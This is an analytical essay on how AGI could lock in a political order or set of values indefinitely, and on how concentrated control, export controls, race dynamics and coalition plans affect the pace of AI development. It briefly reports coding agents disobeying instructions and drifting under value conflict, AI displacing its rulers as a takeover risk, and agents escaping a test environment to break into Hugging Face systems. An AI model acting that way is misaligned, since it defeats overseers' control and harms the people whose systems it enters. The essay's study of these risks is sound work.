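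### How AI could enforce the same rules indefinitely

The most detailed technical case for permanence is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. MacAskill restates the argument for a dominant power, which might be a country, a company or an allied coalition, that wants to preserve a constitution:

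1. The power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal. The goal then exists as numbers, in the model's weights.
2. It stores copies of the weights in many places, so that no fire or bomb can destroy them all.
3. It lets the AGI run the country, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution. These machines also stop anyone from making robots that do not.
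4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time and uses it to check whether newer AIs, which change as they learn, still follow the constitution.

The second step relies on error correction, which is possible for digital information but not for human memory and custom. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a number, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year. If the computer compares the copies every year and restores any that differs from the other two, the number is lost only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million. With five copies, at least three would have to be corrupted in the same year, and the chance falls to about one in 100 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a saboteur with access to every site could corrupt them all.

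MacAskill compares the fourth step to bringing James Madison and Alexander Hamilton back to life to ask them what the American constitution means. Judges today have only the text and the historical record, which each generation reads differently. An AGI reloaded from storage would be the same interpreter that the founders approved.

The argument depends most on alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intend and confirming that it has them. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a system as capable as an AGI, whereas copying and error correction are routine engineering. Copying would also preserve any mistake in the AI's goals. The other assumptions are that no outside power can break the system, that no disaster destroys every copy, and that those in charge want it to last. Finnveden and his co-authors mainly argue that lock-in would be technically possible, and leave open how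 likely anyone is to attempt it.

No political order has stayed fixed, which seems to count against the possibility of permanent rule. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't rule out later stability, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. For example, new inventions have often upset old regimes, but this would stop if a civilisation had discovered nearly everything there was to discover.

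A ruler could put the whole system in place gradually. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to become secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. If they had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, their chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. At that constant risk, they would eventually fall. But if they halved the risk each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, their chance of never falling would be about 81 per cent. The period that decides whether their rule becomes permanent might therefore come early, while their hold on power still looks temporary.

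### Whether the goals would stay the same

Any constitution will face cases that its writers did not foresee. Suppose it gives every person one vote, and someone makes a million digital copies of himself. The text does not settle whether he has one vote or a million. The original AGI could give a ruling, and every copy of it might give the same one, but the ruling would be a new decision. After thousands of such decisions, the system could be consistent with its precedents and still be far from anything its founders wanted.

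Present AI models also behave differently as their circumstances change. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on software tasks in which their instructions conflicted with other values. The agents readily disobeyed instructions that went against strongly held values, such as security and privacy. They tended to resist pressure to give up those values, though one model drifted away from privacy. They also tended to disobey more as a task went on and arguments for doing so accumulated. The remedy in *AGI and Lock-in*, restarting an AI from a saved copy, suits this kind of drift because it would clear the accumulated arguments. But if a ruler merely instructed an AI to enforce a constitution, the values from the AI's training might prevail.

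Checking AIs one at a time could miss a change in the whole population. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) tested AI models that played people with assigned values in repeated conversations. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9 per cent of these personas drifted with the most stable model and 6.4 per cent with the least stable, but the overall spread of values still became systematically distorted. The study used each persona's first two conversations as the baseline, so any distortion that had already happened by then did not count as drift. Similarly, a lock-in system compares new AIs with the original AGI, so it would not detect the error if the original had misunderstood its makers.

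Both experiments used current language models, which are much less capable than the AGI that Finnveden and his co-authors have in mind. They show that stable values do not come automatically, but they cannot show whether a world power could solve this problem if it had centuries to work on it.

AI with fixed values could also slow social change without any ruler planning it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a society in which technology and other outside forces keep changing which norms suit people's circumstances. In the model, AI that keeps old values makes people slower to adapt. If institutions also follow public opinion, they adapt more slowly too, which slows change across the whole society. A slowdown is far weaker than lock-in, but it would give a ruler who wanted permanence less change to suppress.

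### Rule across interstellar distances

A world government might lose control if people or AIs settled other star systems. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A government on Earth could not stop a distant rebellion if news of it took centuries to arrive.

Finnveden's scheme needs no such supervision, because every ship could carry its own copy of the constitutional AGI. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and even to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If one power launched them all, the AGIs could spread its rules without waiting for orders from home.

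Much depends on how easily a star system can defend itself. MacAskill thinks defenders may have a large and lasting advantage, in which case whoever settled a system first could keep it indefinitely. That would protect the original power from outside attack, but also a colony whose AI had drifted from the old rules, since the other systems could not conquer it and restore them. Distance is therefore a strong objection to a permanent single government, but a weaker one to a galaxy of many governments that all began with the same values.

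### Whether the ruler would stay in charge

An AI strong enough to defeat every foreign army would probably also be strong enough to defeat the people who built it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against racing to superintelligence because the owner of a technology that gives a decisive military advantage is likely to lose control of it, with catastrophic results. A ruler who wants permanent power faces the greatest risk when AI takes over the police and army, because people could then no longer overrule it. The AI may displace him if he hands over these powers before he can verify its goals, but while he waits, he still depends on human soldiers and officials who may desert him.

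If the ruler lost control to AI, the ruler's power would end, but nobody else would necessarily regain their freedom. MacAskill expects that an AI that displaced humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. The AI could protect its goals with the same copies and checks, so the outcome might be just as permanent.

A human ruler might also choose to give up power, or to consult widely before deciding what to do with it. The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly in 1946, though only on conditions the Soviet Union would not accept. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might step down, but sees several reasons to expect otherwise. Power helps achieve almost any goal, and a ruler who could live forever would have more to lose by resigning. The people most likely to become dictators are also more likely than average to be narcissistic or sadistic. Even a decent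 government might think it reckless to leave fascists any chance of one day taking over.

He supports this with historical cases in which rulers tried to make their beliefs permanent. Pope Innocent III began a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 none were left in Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass and was executing Catholics. Such attempts are common, but Mary's policy did not survive her death. If an AGI had been enforcing Mary's laws, Elizabeth might have been unable to repeal them.

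### Permanent rulers, permanent values and open rules

The simplest form of lock-in would keep one person or group in power, but it is also the most exposed to the ruler's errors and changes of mind. Even when a ruler falls, autocracy often survives. *Autocratic Breakdown* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), which covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, reports that about half of all regime changes led from one autocracy to another.

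Values can outlast the people who first held them. Finnveden and his co-authors define value lock-in as a sharp narrowing of the range of values that powerful actors might adopt, where the range is very unlikely to widen again. Governments could still rise and fall within that range. MacAskill considers value lock-in more important than the survival of any particular regime. He thinks the American founders could be an early example, since the liberal values they wrote into the constitution have lasted, in modified form, for over two centuries. If the United States were the first to reach superintelligence, and AGI then enforced institutions based on those values, the values might last for an extremely long time.

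A third possibility is to lock in a procedure that lets people keep changing their minds. An AGI could enforce a constitution that guarantees elections, allows amendments and forbids anyone to seize permanent power. Two countries could similarly bind themselves by building all their military and police AIs to obey a treaty between them. Each country would need to inspect the other's AIs closely enough to confirm that they would obey the treaty, which is not yet possible.

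In *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar propose that members of the first AGI project agree on a governing structure that expires after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and negotiate a lasting one later with help from advanced AI. Each country's share of the votes would stay fixed in the meantime, because otherwise a member could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair if populations changed greatly, which is another reason for the arrangement to expire.

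An AI used to prevent permanent rule would need many of the same capabilities as one used to enforce it. It would have to recognise an attempt to seize power and be strong enough to defeat it, even if the attempt came from the people who normally give it orders. An expiry date would restrain an interim government only if that government could not change the AI's instructions before then.

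## How concentrated control changes the speed of AI development

If a bloc held most of the world's chips and researchers, it might speed up the arrival of transformative AI by combining them. It might also delay that arrival by restraining its own developers or keeping chips from its rivals.

### Why progress could speed up or slow down

Competing laboratories duplicate much of one another's work, because each runs its own experiments and keeps many of the results secret. A joint project could run each experiment once and use all its chips for one model. Suppose that research speed rises with the square root of computing power. If four laboratories with equal computing power pooled their chips, they would advance twice as fast as each did alone. The gain would be smaller if they had already been copying one another's discoveries.

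Governments could also add public money. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but think it may feel compelled to try if Americans keep saying the two countries are in a race. A bloc that openly set out to win would provoke China more than such talk does.

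Companies can provoke each other in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

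Concentrated control can also slow development. A developer with few competitors has less reason to hurry, and one that needs official approval has to wait for it. Approval requirements may also reduce competition, because a small company cannot easily prepare for a review whose rules it has never seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the unpublished American rules for reviewing frontier models, but most open-source developers have not.

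Export restrictions cost the bloc's own companies money that they could have spent on research. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Nvidia earned $12–15 billion in 2024 from the H20, a chip it designed to comply with American export rules, and wrote off $5.5 billion when Washington banned the chip in April 2025. The loss matters less while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can use much of the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for American customers. The risk analysis firm RANE warns that American limits on releasing and exporting AI models could also slow innovation at home and help Chinese developers sell abroad.

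### How competition makes teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between $n$ teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

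A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ it does not care who wins, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider first a race in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each then has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cut also costs it $\varepsilon/n$, because its AI is now more likely to fail if it does win. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

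$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With $\mu = 2$ and maximum enmity, two teams would take every precaution, but five would choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

The model has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 2$, they give these risks of disaster:

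| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by cutting corners on safety. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the second team divided by the level of enmity. If the margin is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 at maximum enmity and 0.6 when enmity is half as strong.

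More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. The best of five teams is then rarely weak enough to gamble. At $\mu = 5$ and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The model implies that merging allied teams into a bloc would normally let them work more slowly and carefully. But the merger could make the remaining rival more hostile. Suppose five teams with an enmity of 0.5 became two blocs with an enmity of 1. If both sides knew all the capabilities, the risk would fall only from 45 to 42 per cent, because the extra hostility would cancel most of the benefit of having fewer competitors.

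The model does not include calendar time, so it cannot predict how many months a merger would add. It also assumes that every pair of teams is equally hostile, but an American laboratory probably fears a Chinese victory more than a victory by another American company.

### Whether a monopolist innovates more slowly

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because some of the monopolist's new profits only replace profits it already had. For example, if a monopolist earns 100 a year and an invention would raise this to 130, the monopolist gains 30 by inventing it, while an outsider who invented it and took over the market would gain 130.

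The argument assumes that the monopolist is secure. If an outsider could use the invention to enter the market, leaving each firm with 40, the monopolist would gain 90 by inventing it first and the outsider only 40. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this point in 1982. A bloc might therefore let research slow down if it had no serious rival, but it would have a strong reason to continue if it expected China to catch up.

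Innovation may be fastest when competition is moderate. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied British firms, using profit margins to measure competition, and found that patenting rose with competition up to a point, then fell. They argue that closely matched firms innovate to get ahead of each other, but very strong competition leaves a firm that has fallen behind with too little to gain from catching up. However, Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers.

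Evidence from computer chips suggests that technology may improve faster under a monopoly. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon (2011) estimated that Intel's processors would have improved 4.2 per cent faster without its competitor AMD, though buyers would have paid more. Intel's customers already owned working processors, so even as a monopolist it would have had to offer better ones to keep selling. AI companies face less of this pressure because their customers usually pay for continued use.

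This evidence is by analogy, because the studies concern companies that want profit, while governments may fund AI for security at any price. Still, frontier AI does look like a contest between closely matched firms. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Meta and SpaceX's AI division released updated models in the same week of July 2026 as OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Merging such companies would pool their chips but remove some of the pressure that makes them hurry.

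### When a leader and a follower would both pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes a common objection to slowing down, that each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In the paper's game, a leader and a follower each choose to pause or race towards superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Pausing removes that risk.

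The outcome depends on four quantities:

- **The capability gap** determines each side's chance of winning when both choose the same policy.
- **The winner's advantage**, $W$, runs from 0, if it does not matter who wins, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of losing control**, $C$, is measured against the value of a safe win. If $C$ is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
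- **Uncertainty**, $\sigma$, makes a small advantage less decisive.

Let $q$ be the rival's chance of winning when both sides choose the same policy, $s = 0.85$ the safety level of a state that races, and $B = (1-s)/\sigma$. A state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-\exp(-B)\right)q - 1$$

A state that expects its rival to race will pause anyway if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(\exp(B)-1\right)q - 1$$

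With $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the thresholds are about $5.2q-1$ and $19.7q-1$. The table applies them to two equal blocs and to a leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning. It uses the paper's names for the four possible worlds.

| World | What happens | Equal blocs | Leader with a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | $C$ below 1.6 | Does not occur |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | $C$ from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
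| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | $C$ below 3.9 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | $C$ above 8.9 | $C$ above 3.9 |

A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. Its effect on the follower depends on how bad a catastrophe would be ($C$). If $C$ is 5, equal blocs would need to trust each other to pause, but a far weaker follower would pause without any agreement. If $C$ is 3, concentration could prevent an agreement to pause that equal blocs might have kept, because the weaker follower would race to raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent.

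Pausing becomes easier when winning matters less or the result is harder to predict. For equal blocs, lowering $W$ to 0.7 cuts the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the second from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling $\sigma$ instead cuts them to 0.8 and 2.2.

The game is a doubtful guide to a real moratorium, because when both sides pause, somebody still builds superintelligence, with complete safety, and the leader usually wins. A "pause" here is closer to very careful development than to a ban, and a state might be less willing to accept a ban that left nobody with superintelligence. The players also move only once, so neither can wait to see whether the other is cheating.

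Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite opinion polls, warnings from leading researchers, and the AI safety institutes that governments began founding in 2023. But the government with the largest lead in AI may not share this view. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

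### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is 12 months from superintelligence at full speed, and the follower is three months behind and equally fast. The follower will arrive in 15 months, so the leader can slow to 80 per cent of full speed and still arrive no later than the follower.

If chip restrictions halve the follower's speed, it will need 30 months to do the same work. The leader can then slow to 40 per cent. In general, if the goal is $g$ months away, the follower is $L$ months behind, and it works at a fraction $f$ of full speed, the leader's slowest safe speed is

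$$v = \frac{gf}{g+L}$$

| Follower's lag | Leader's time and speed if the follower works at full speed | Leader's time and speed if the follower works at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13 months, 92% | 26 months, 46% |
| 3 months | 15 months, 80% | 30 months, 40% |
| 12 months | 24 months, 50% | 48 months, 25% |

Slowing the follower can help the leader more than a longer lead. In this example, halving the follower's speed gives the leader as much time as increasing the follower's lag from three months to 18 months. Slowing the follower is also hard. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the bloc would have to take away three quarters of the follower's chips to halve its speed.

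At these speeds, the leader uses up its whole lead and both sides finish at the same time. A leader that wanted to finish even one month ahead of an equally fast follower would have 14 months, so it would have to work at 86 per cent of full speed.

Theft immediately shortens the available time. Suppose the leader is working at 80 per cent of full speed. After five months it has done four months' worth of work and has eight left. If the follower then steals its model and methods, it will also have eight months of work left and, at full speed, will finish in month 13. The leader would finish in month 15 at its current pace, and could only tie if it returned to full speed.

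A hidden project could be worse. Suppose the leader has slowed to 40 per cent of full speed because it believes the follower will need 30 months, while a secret laboratory is one month behind and working at full speed. The secret laboratory will finish in month 13, when the leader will have done about five months of work. To avoid losing, the leader would have to discover the project and return to full speed within about seven weeks. It may have many places to watch, since a 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

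The example assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. But a follower that relies on copying would slow down when the leader did, because it would have less to copy. The leader would then have more time than the formula suggests.

Even so, today's lead of a few months may be too short to make superintelligence safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that would take many years.

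### How much chip controls have slowed China

Brookings says Chinese models lag by several months because the export controls caused a shortage of computing power. The shortage is real. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had cut sales of its coding service to 20 per cent of their earlier level, raised its prices and refunded some customers. DeepSeek had an outage of nearly 12 hours in March, and ByteDance switched off an AI phone feature over the Spring Festival to save chips.

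These problems mainly affect serving customers, but they also affect research, since a chip being used to serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. GovConWire reported that the controls had discouraged many Chinese companies from attempting cutting-edge AI. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said in early 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening.

It is difficult to say how much faster China would have advanced without the controls, but the size of the gap over time gives a clue. If Chinese developers were working at half the American speed, they would fall another six months behind every year. Instead, their public models have stayed within months of the frontier, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed. The controls may have delayed China by a fixed amount without slowing it much since then, or copying may have made up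 for the lost speed.

The effect of a chip shortage depends on how much progress comes from computing power and how much from better methods. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They also found that growth in computing power improved performance more than better methods did.

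At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's computing power would need about 22 months of improvements in methods to match the leader's present model. China has roughly a seventh of America's AI compute but lags by much less than 22 months, partly because several companies share the American total, so no single laboratory has seven times the chips of its Chinese counterpart. Smuggled and rented chips also help, as does distillation. Developers can therefore avoid much of the effect of a national chip shortage for a while, especially if they concentrate their chips on a few models.

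The controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips. Washington began cutting Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and by 2023 the company was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. DeepSeek has since optimised its V4 model for Huawei's AI chips. Huawei says that by 2031 it will match TSMC's most advanced planned process by stacking chips, which would not require ASML's best machines.

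Brookings argues that American policy pushed China toward domestic chips. Washington allowed the H20, banned it and allowed it again within a few months, so Chinese officials had good reason not to depend on the more powerful H200. But the article describes how China also kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market for years so that its own payment network could grow. China did that without an American embargo forcing it to, so it might have promoted domestic chips anyway.

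Whether the controls slow China overall therefore depends on when transformative AI arrives. Huawei still makes less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, so the controls probably slow Chinese AI in the late 2020s. If transformative AI arrives much later, the controls may have helped create a competitor that no longer needs American chips. The analyst Timothy B. Lee similarly thought the Diffusion Rule suited a world where transformative AI arrives within three to five years.

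### Delayed releases and delayed development

The American government held back two leading models for less than three weeks each in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small approved group on 26 June, and the government cleared it for general release 12 days later, according to Techopedia. The public got it the next day.

While the public waits for a model, the company can keep using it, including to help build the next one. If the government held every new model for 13 days, each release would come 13 days later, but new models would still come out just as often. The holds could slow development indirectly by reducing revenue or taking up staff time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials.

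A delayed release can also slow a follower more than the leader. Chinese developers cannot distil a model until they can use it, so they lose time while the leader's researchers keep working.

Restrictions inside a company affect development more directly. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after some of its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, but much of the work on it had probably finished before August, so the release is weak evidence about how the pause affected development.

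In November Anthropic postponed a new model's public release by six weeks to improve its safeguards and limited its employees' use of a frontier model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company will also try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train later ones. Unlike a delay before public release, this wait would recur in every generation. If a generation takes 18 weeks to develop, and nobody can do other useful work during the wait, each generation would take 20 weeks and progress would be 10 per cent slower.

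The difference grows as AI does more of the research. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Google DeepMind's measurements showed no such acceleration at its own laboratory. But if Amodei is right about the industry, a government that controlled only public releases would not restrict the main source of the speed-up, and the laboratories' internal models could move further ahead of the public ones.

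## Plans for a coalition to set the pace

In 2026, governments and companies slowed frontier AI one model at a time, usually for a few weeks. Several writers have proposed lasting arrangements that would let a group of states decide how fast AI develops. The table compares four of them, with a design from Forethought as the example of a joint project.

| | Democratic lead | Joint project | US–China halt | Pause after victory |
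|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Democracies first, others later | The US and eight allies, others by invitation | The US and China first, then nearly all states | The winning country or coalition |
| Who holds the models | Mostly American companies | The project, with the stored weights split among its founders | Their present owners, on monitored chips | The winner |
| What stops outsiders from racing | Denial of chips and models | Loss of AI-related trade | Chip tracking, sanctions, sabotage if necessary | Surveillance and force |
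| Who sets the pace | Companies, unless a government blocks a release | Members, by weighted vote | A council led by the US and China | The winner |
| What excluded states receive | A chance to join if they meet the standards | A share of profits, AI services, promises to respect their sovereignty | Security and AI for permitted uses, if they sign | Whatever the winner grants |
| What prevents abuse | Bans on AI repression, limits on governments and companies | Votes and kill switches | Each power inspects the other | The winner's restraint |

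The democratic lead and the pause after victory both require dominance first. In the democratic lead, democracies would get well ahead of China and then negotiate from a position of strength. The pause after victory would begin only once one side could disarm all the others. A US–China halt would replace the contest with an agreement between the two main rivals. In a joint project, members would agree to share a monopoly on AGI, but countries outside it would have little choice about whether that monopoly existed.

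### A lead held by democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its members would secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep it from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that supported them. Amodei hoped that the remaining adversaries would eventually rather join on those terms than compete.

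Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out a fuller version in June 2026. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny both to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI and would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world.

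Companies in the coalition would still decide how fast to develop AI. Independent assessors would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government could then block or reverse a model's release. Amodei wants members to coordinate their standards, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs.

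Since most frontier developers are American, the US government would in practice decide which models to hold back. Amodei's proposed safeguards against arbitrary decisions might have prevented the June order against Anthropic's models, but they would not have given Britain or France a vote on it. Even if the government blocked a release, companies could still use their newest models internally to build the next ones. Amodei accepts that governments may need stronger measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

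Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month before Amodei's essay, describes the lead the company wants. In the better of two scenarios, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the gap is growing. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces and selling it cheaply abroad.

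To reach the better scenario, Anthropic recommends three policies:

- stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including on smuggling and on the use of foreign data centres
- action against the distillation of American models by Chinese developers
- promotion of American AI exports.

The company expects an advantage in computing power to compound, because more chips allow more experiments and better models help build their successors. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, up from about seven times now.

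Anthropic argues that a longer lead would also make AI safer, because a close race discourages careful testing and regulation. In the previous section's example, a leader 24 months ahead of an equally fast follower could spend three years on work that would take one year at full speed. But Anthropic proposes no rule requiring anyone to use the lead this way, and American companies could just as easily use it to get further ahead.

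Anthropic also expects talks with China on safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests otherwise, since the Soviet Union rejected American terms for inspection while the United States had the only atomic bombs.

Anthropic would profit from all three policies. Chip controls and action against distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and export promotion would help it find customers. In its better scenario, Chinese AI firms compete for business only in a small group of autocracies. This doesn't make Anthropic wrong, and the compulsory tests Amodei proposes would impose costs on his own company.

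Still, the forecast of a much longer lead needs an independent check, which the American rule of November 2026 may soon provide. The rule restricts China's use of foreign data centres, as Anthropic had asked. If Anthropic is right that rented chips help China stay close, the lead should start to grow as Chinese developers train their next models.

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a related case but expects the US government to take charge of building superintelligence. He thinks a comfortable lead would let the project slow down for safety at the critical moment. Close allies would take part, and other countries would get access to AI for peaceful uses in return for accepting the arrangement.

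The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's security interests. His main objection is that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so whichever country won the race, whether the United States or China, would lose control of what it had built.

Amodei's proposals partly answer this, since the compulsory tests would cover loss of control and a lead would give the coalition time to fix any problems they revealed. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the problem is. A two-year lead would be ample if researchers need six months of careful work, but if they need many years, as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects, the coalition would run out of time unless it also persuaded China to stop.

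Jordan Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to limiting the coalition to democracies. A pathogen designed with AI would threaten both members and non-members, so inspectors need access wherever the danger arises, including in unfriendly countries. Countries are also more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Ryan points out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections applied to rivals as well as friends. He wants the United Nations to start work on verifying frontier AI, and a body with broad membership to certify the most dangerous systems.

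The nuclear comparison only partly supports Ryan. The treaty bound both the United States and the Soviet Union, but it let five states keep their bombs while the others promised not to acquire any. Ryan acknowledges that inspections are hard to negotiate. In 2001, after a decade of work, the United States walked away from talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons. He takes this difficulty as a reason to begin early. Amodei could reply that he wants his coalition to grow until it includes everyone, but countries that joined later would have to meet standards they had no part in setting.

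The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* highlights Amodei's comparison of a country without powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing modern Marines. Amodei thinks a three-year lag might be enough to put a country in that position. If China's leaders read this and believed him, they would have a strong reason to steal the front-runner's models or sabotage its data centres before the gap grew that large.

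### A joint project by allied governments

Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that build on one another:

1. National regulators require companies to report large training runs, assess the risks, protect their models from theft and submit them for testing.
2. An international AI agency checks that governments enforce these rules.
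3. A Secure Chips Agreement lets only countries that pass the agency's checks import the most advanced chips.
4. The United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together.

Access to chips gives countries a reason to take part. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each kind of dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 worldwide. He acknowledges that the scheme would be much less useful if developers could train frontier models with few chips, or with chips spread over many small sites.

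The joint project would begin as a pilot, expand if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining private projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects the four institutions to take years or decades to build. If AGI arrives within a few years, companies may build it before the pilot ends.

Cost is one reason for states to develop advanced AI together. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, on a site that needs as much electricity as a city of a million people. This would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But American companies already own most of the world's AI compute, so the United States may not need its allies' money.

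Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out how such a project might govern itself. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, but both Taiwan and China could invest. Members would promise to get the project's approval before using more than 10^27 operations to train a model outside it.

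Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI. With no competitor close behind, it could pause for a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems could do much more safety research than people can today. It could also hold back the most dangerous uses of AI while developing others, and its model weights would be easier to protect.

Each member's votes would depend on its share of ownership, as in Intelsat. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would share another 10 per cent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. With its majority, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its goals, would need two thirds of the votes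 and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

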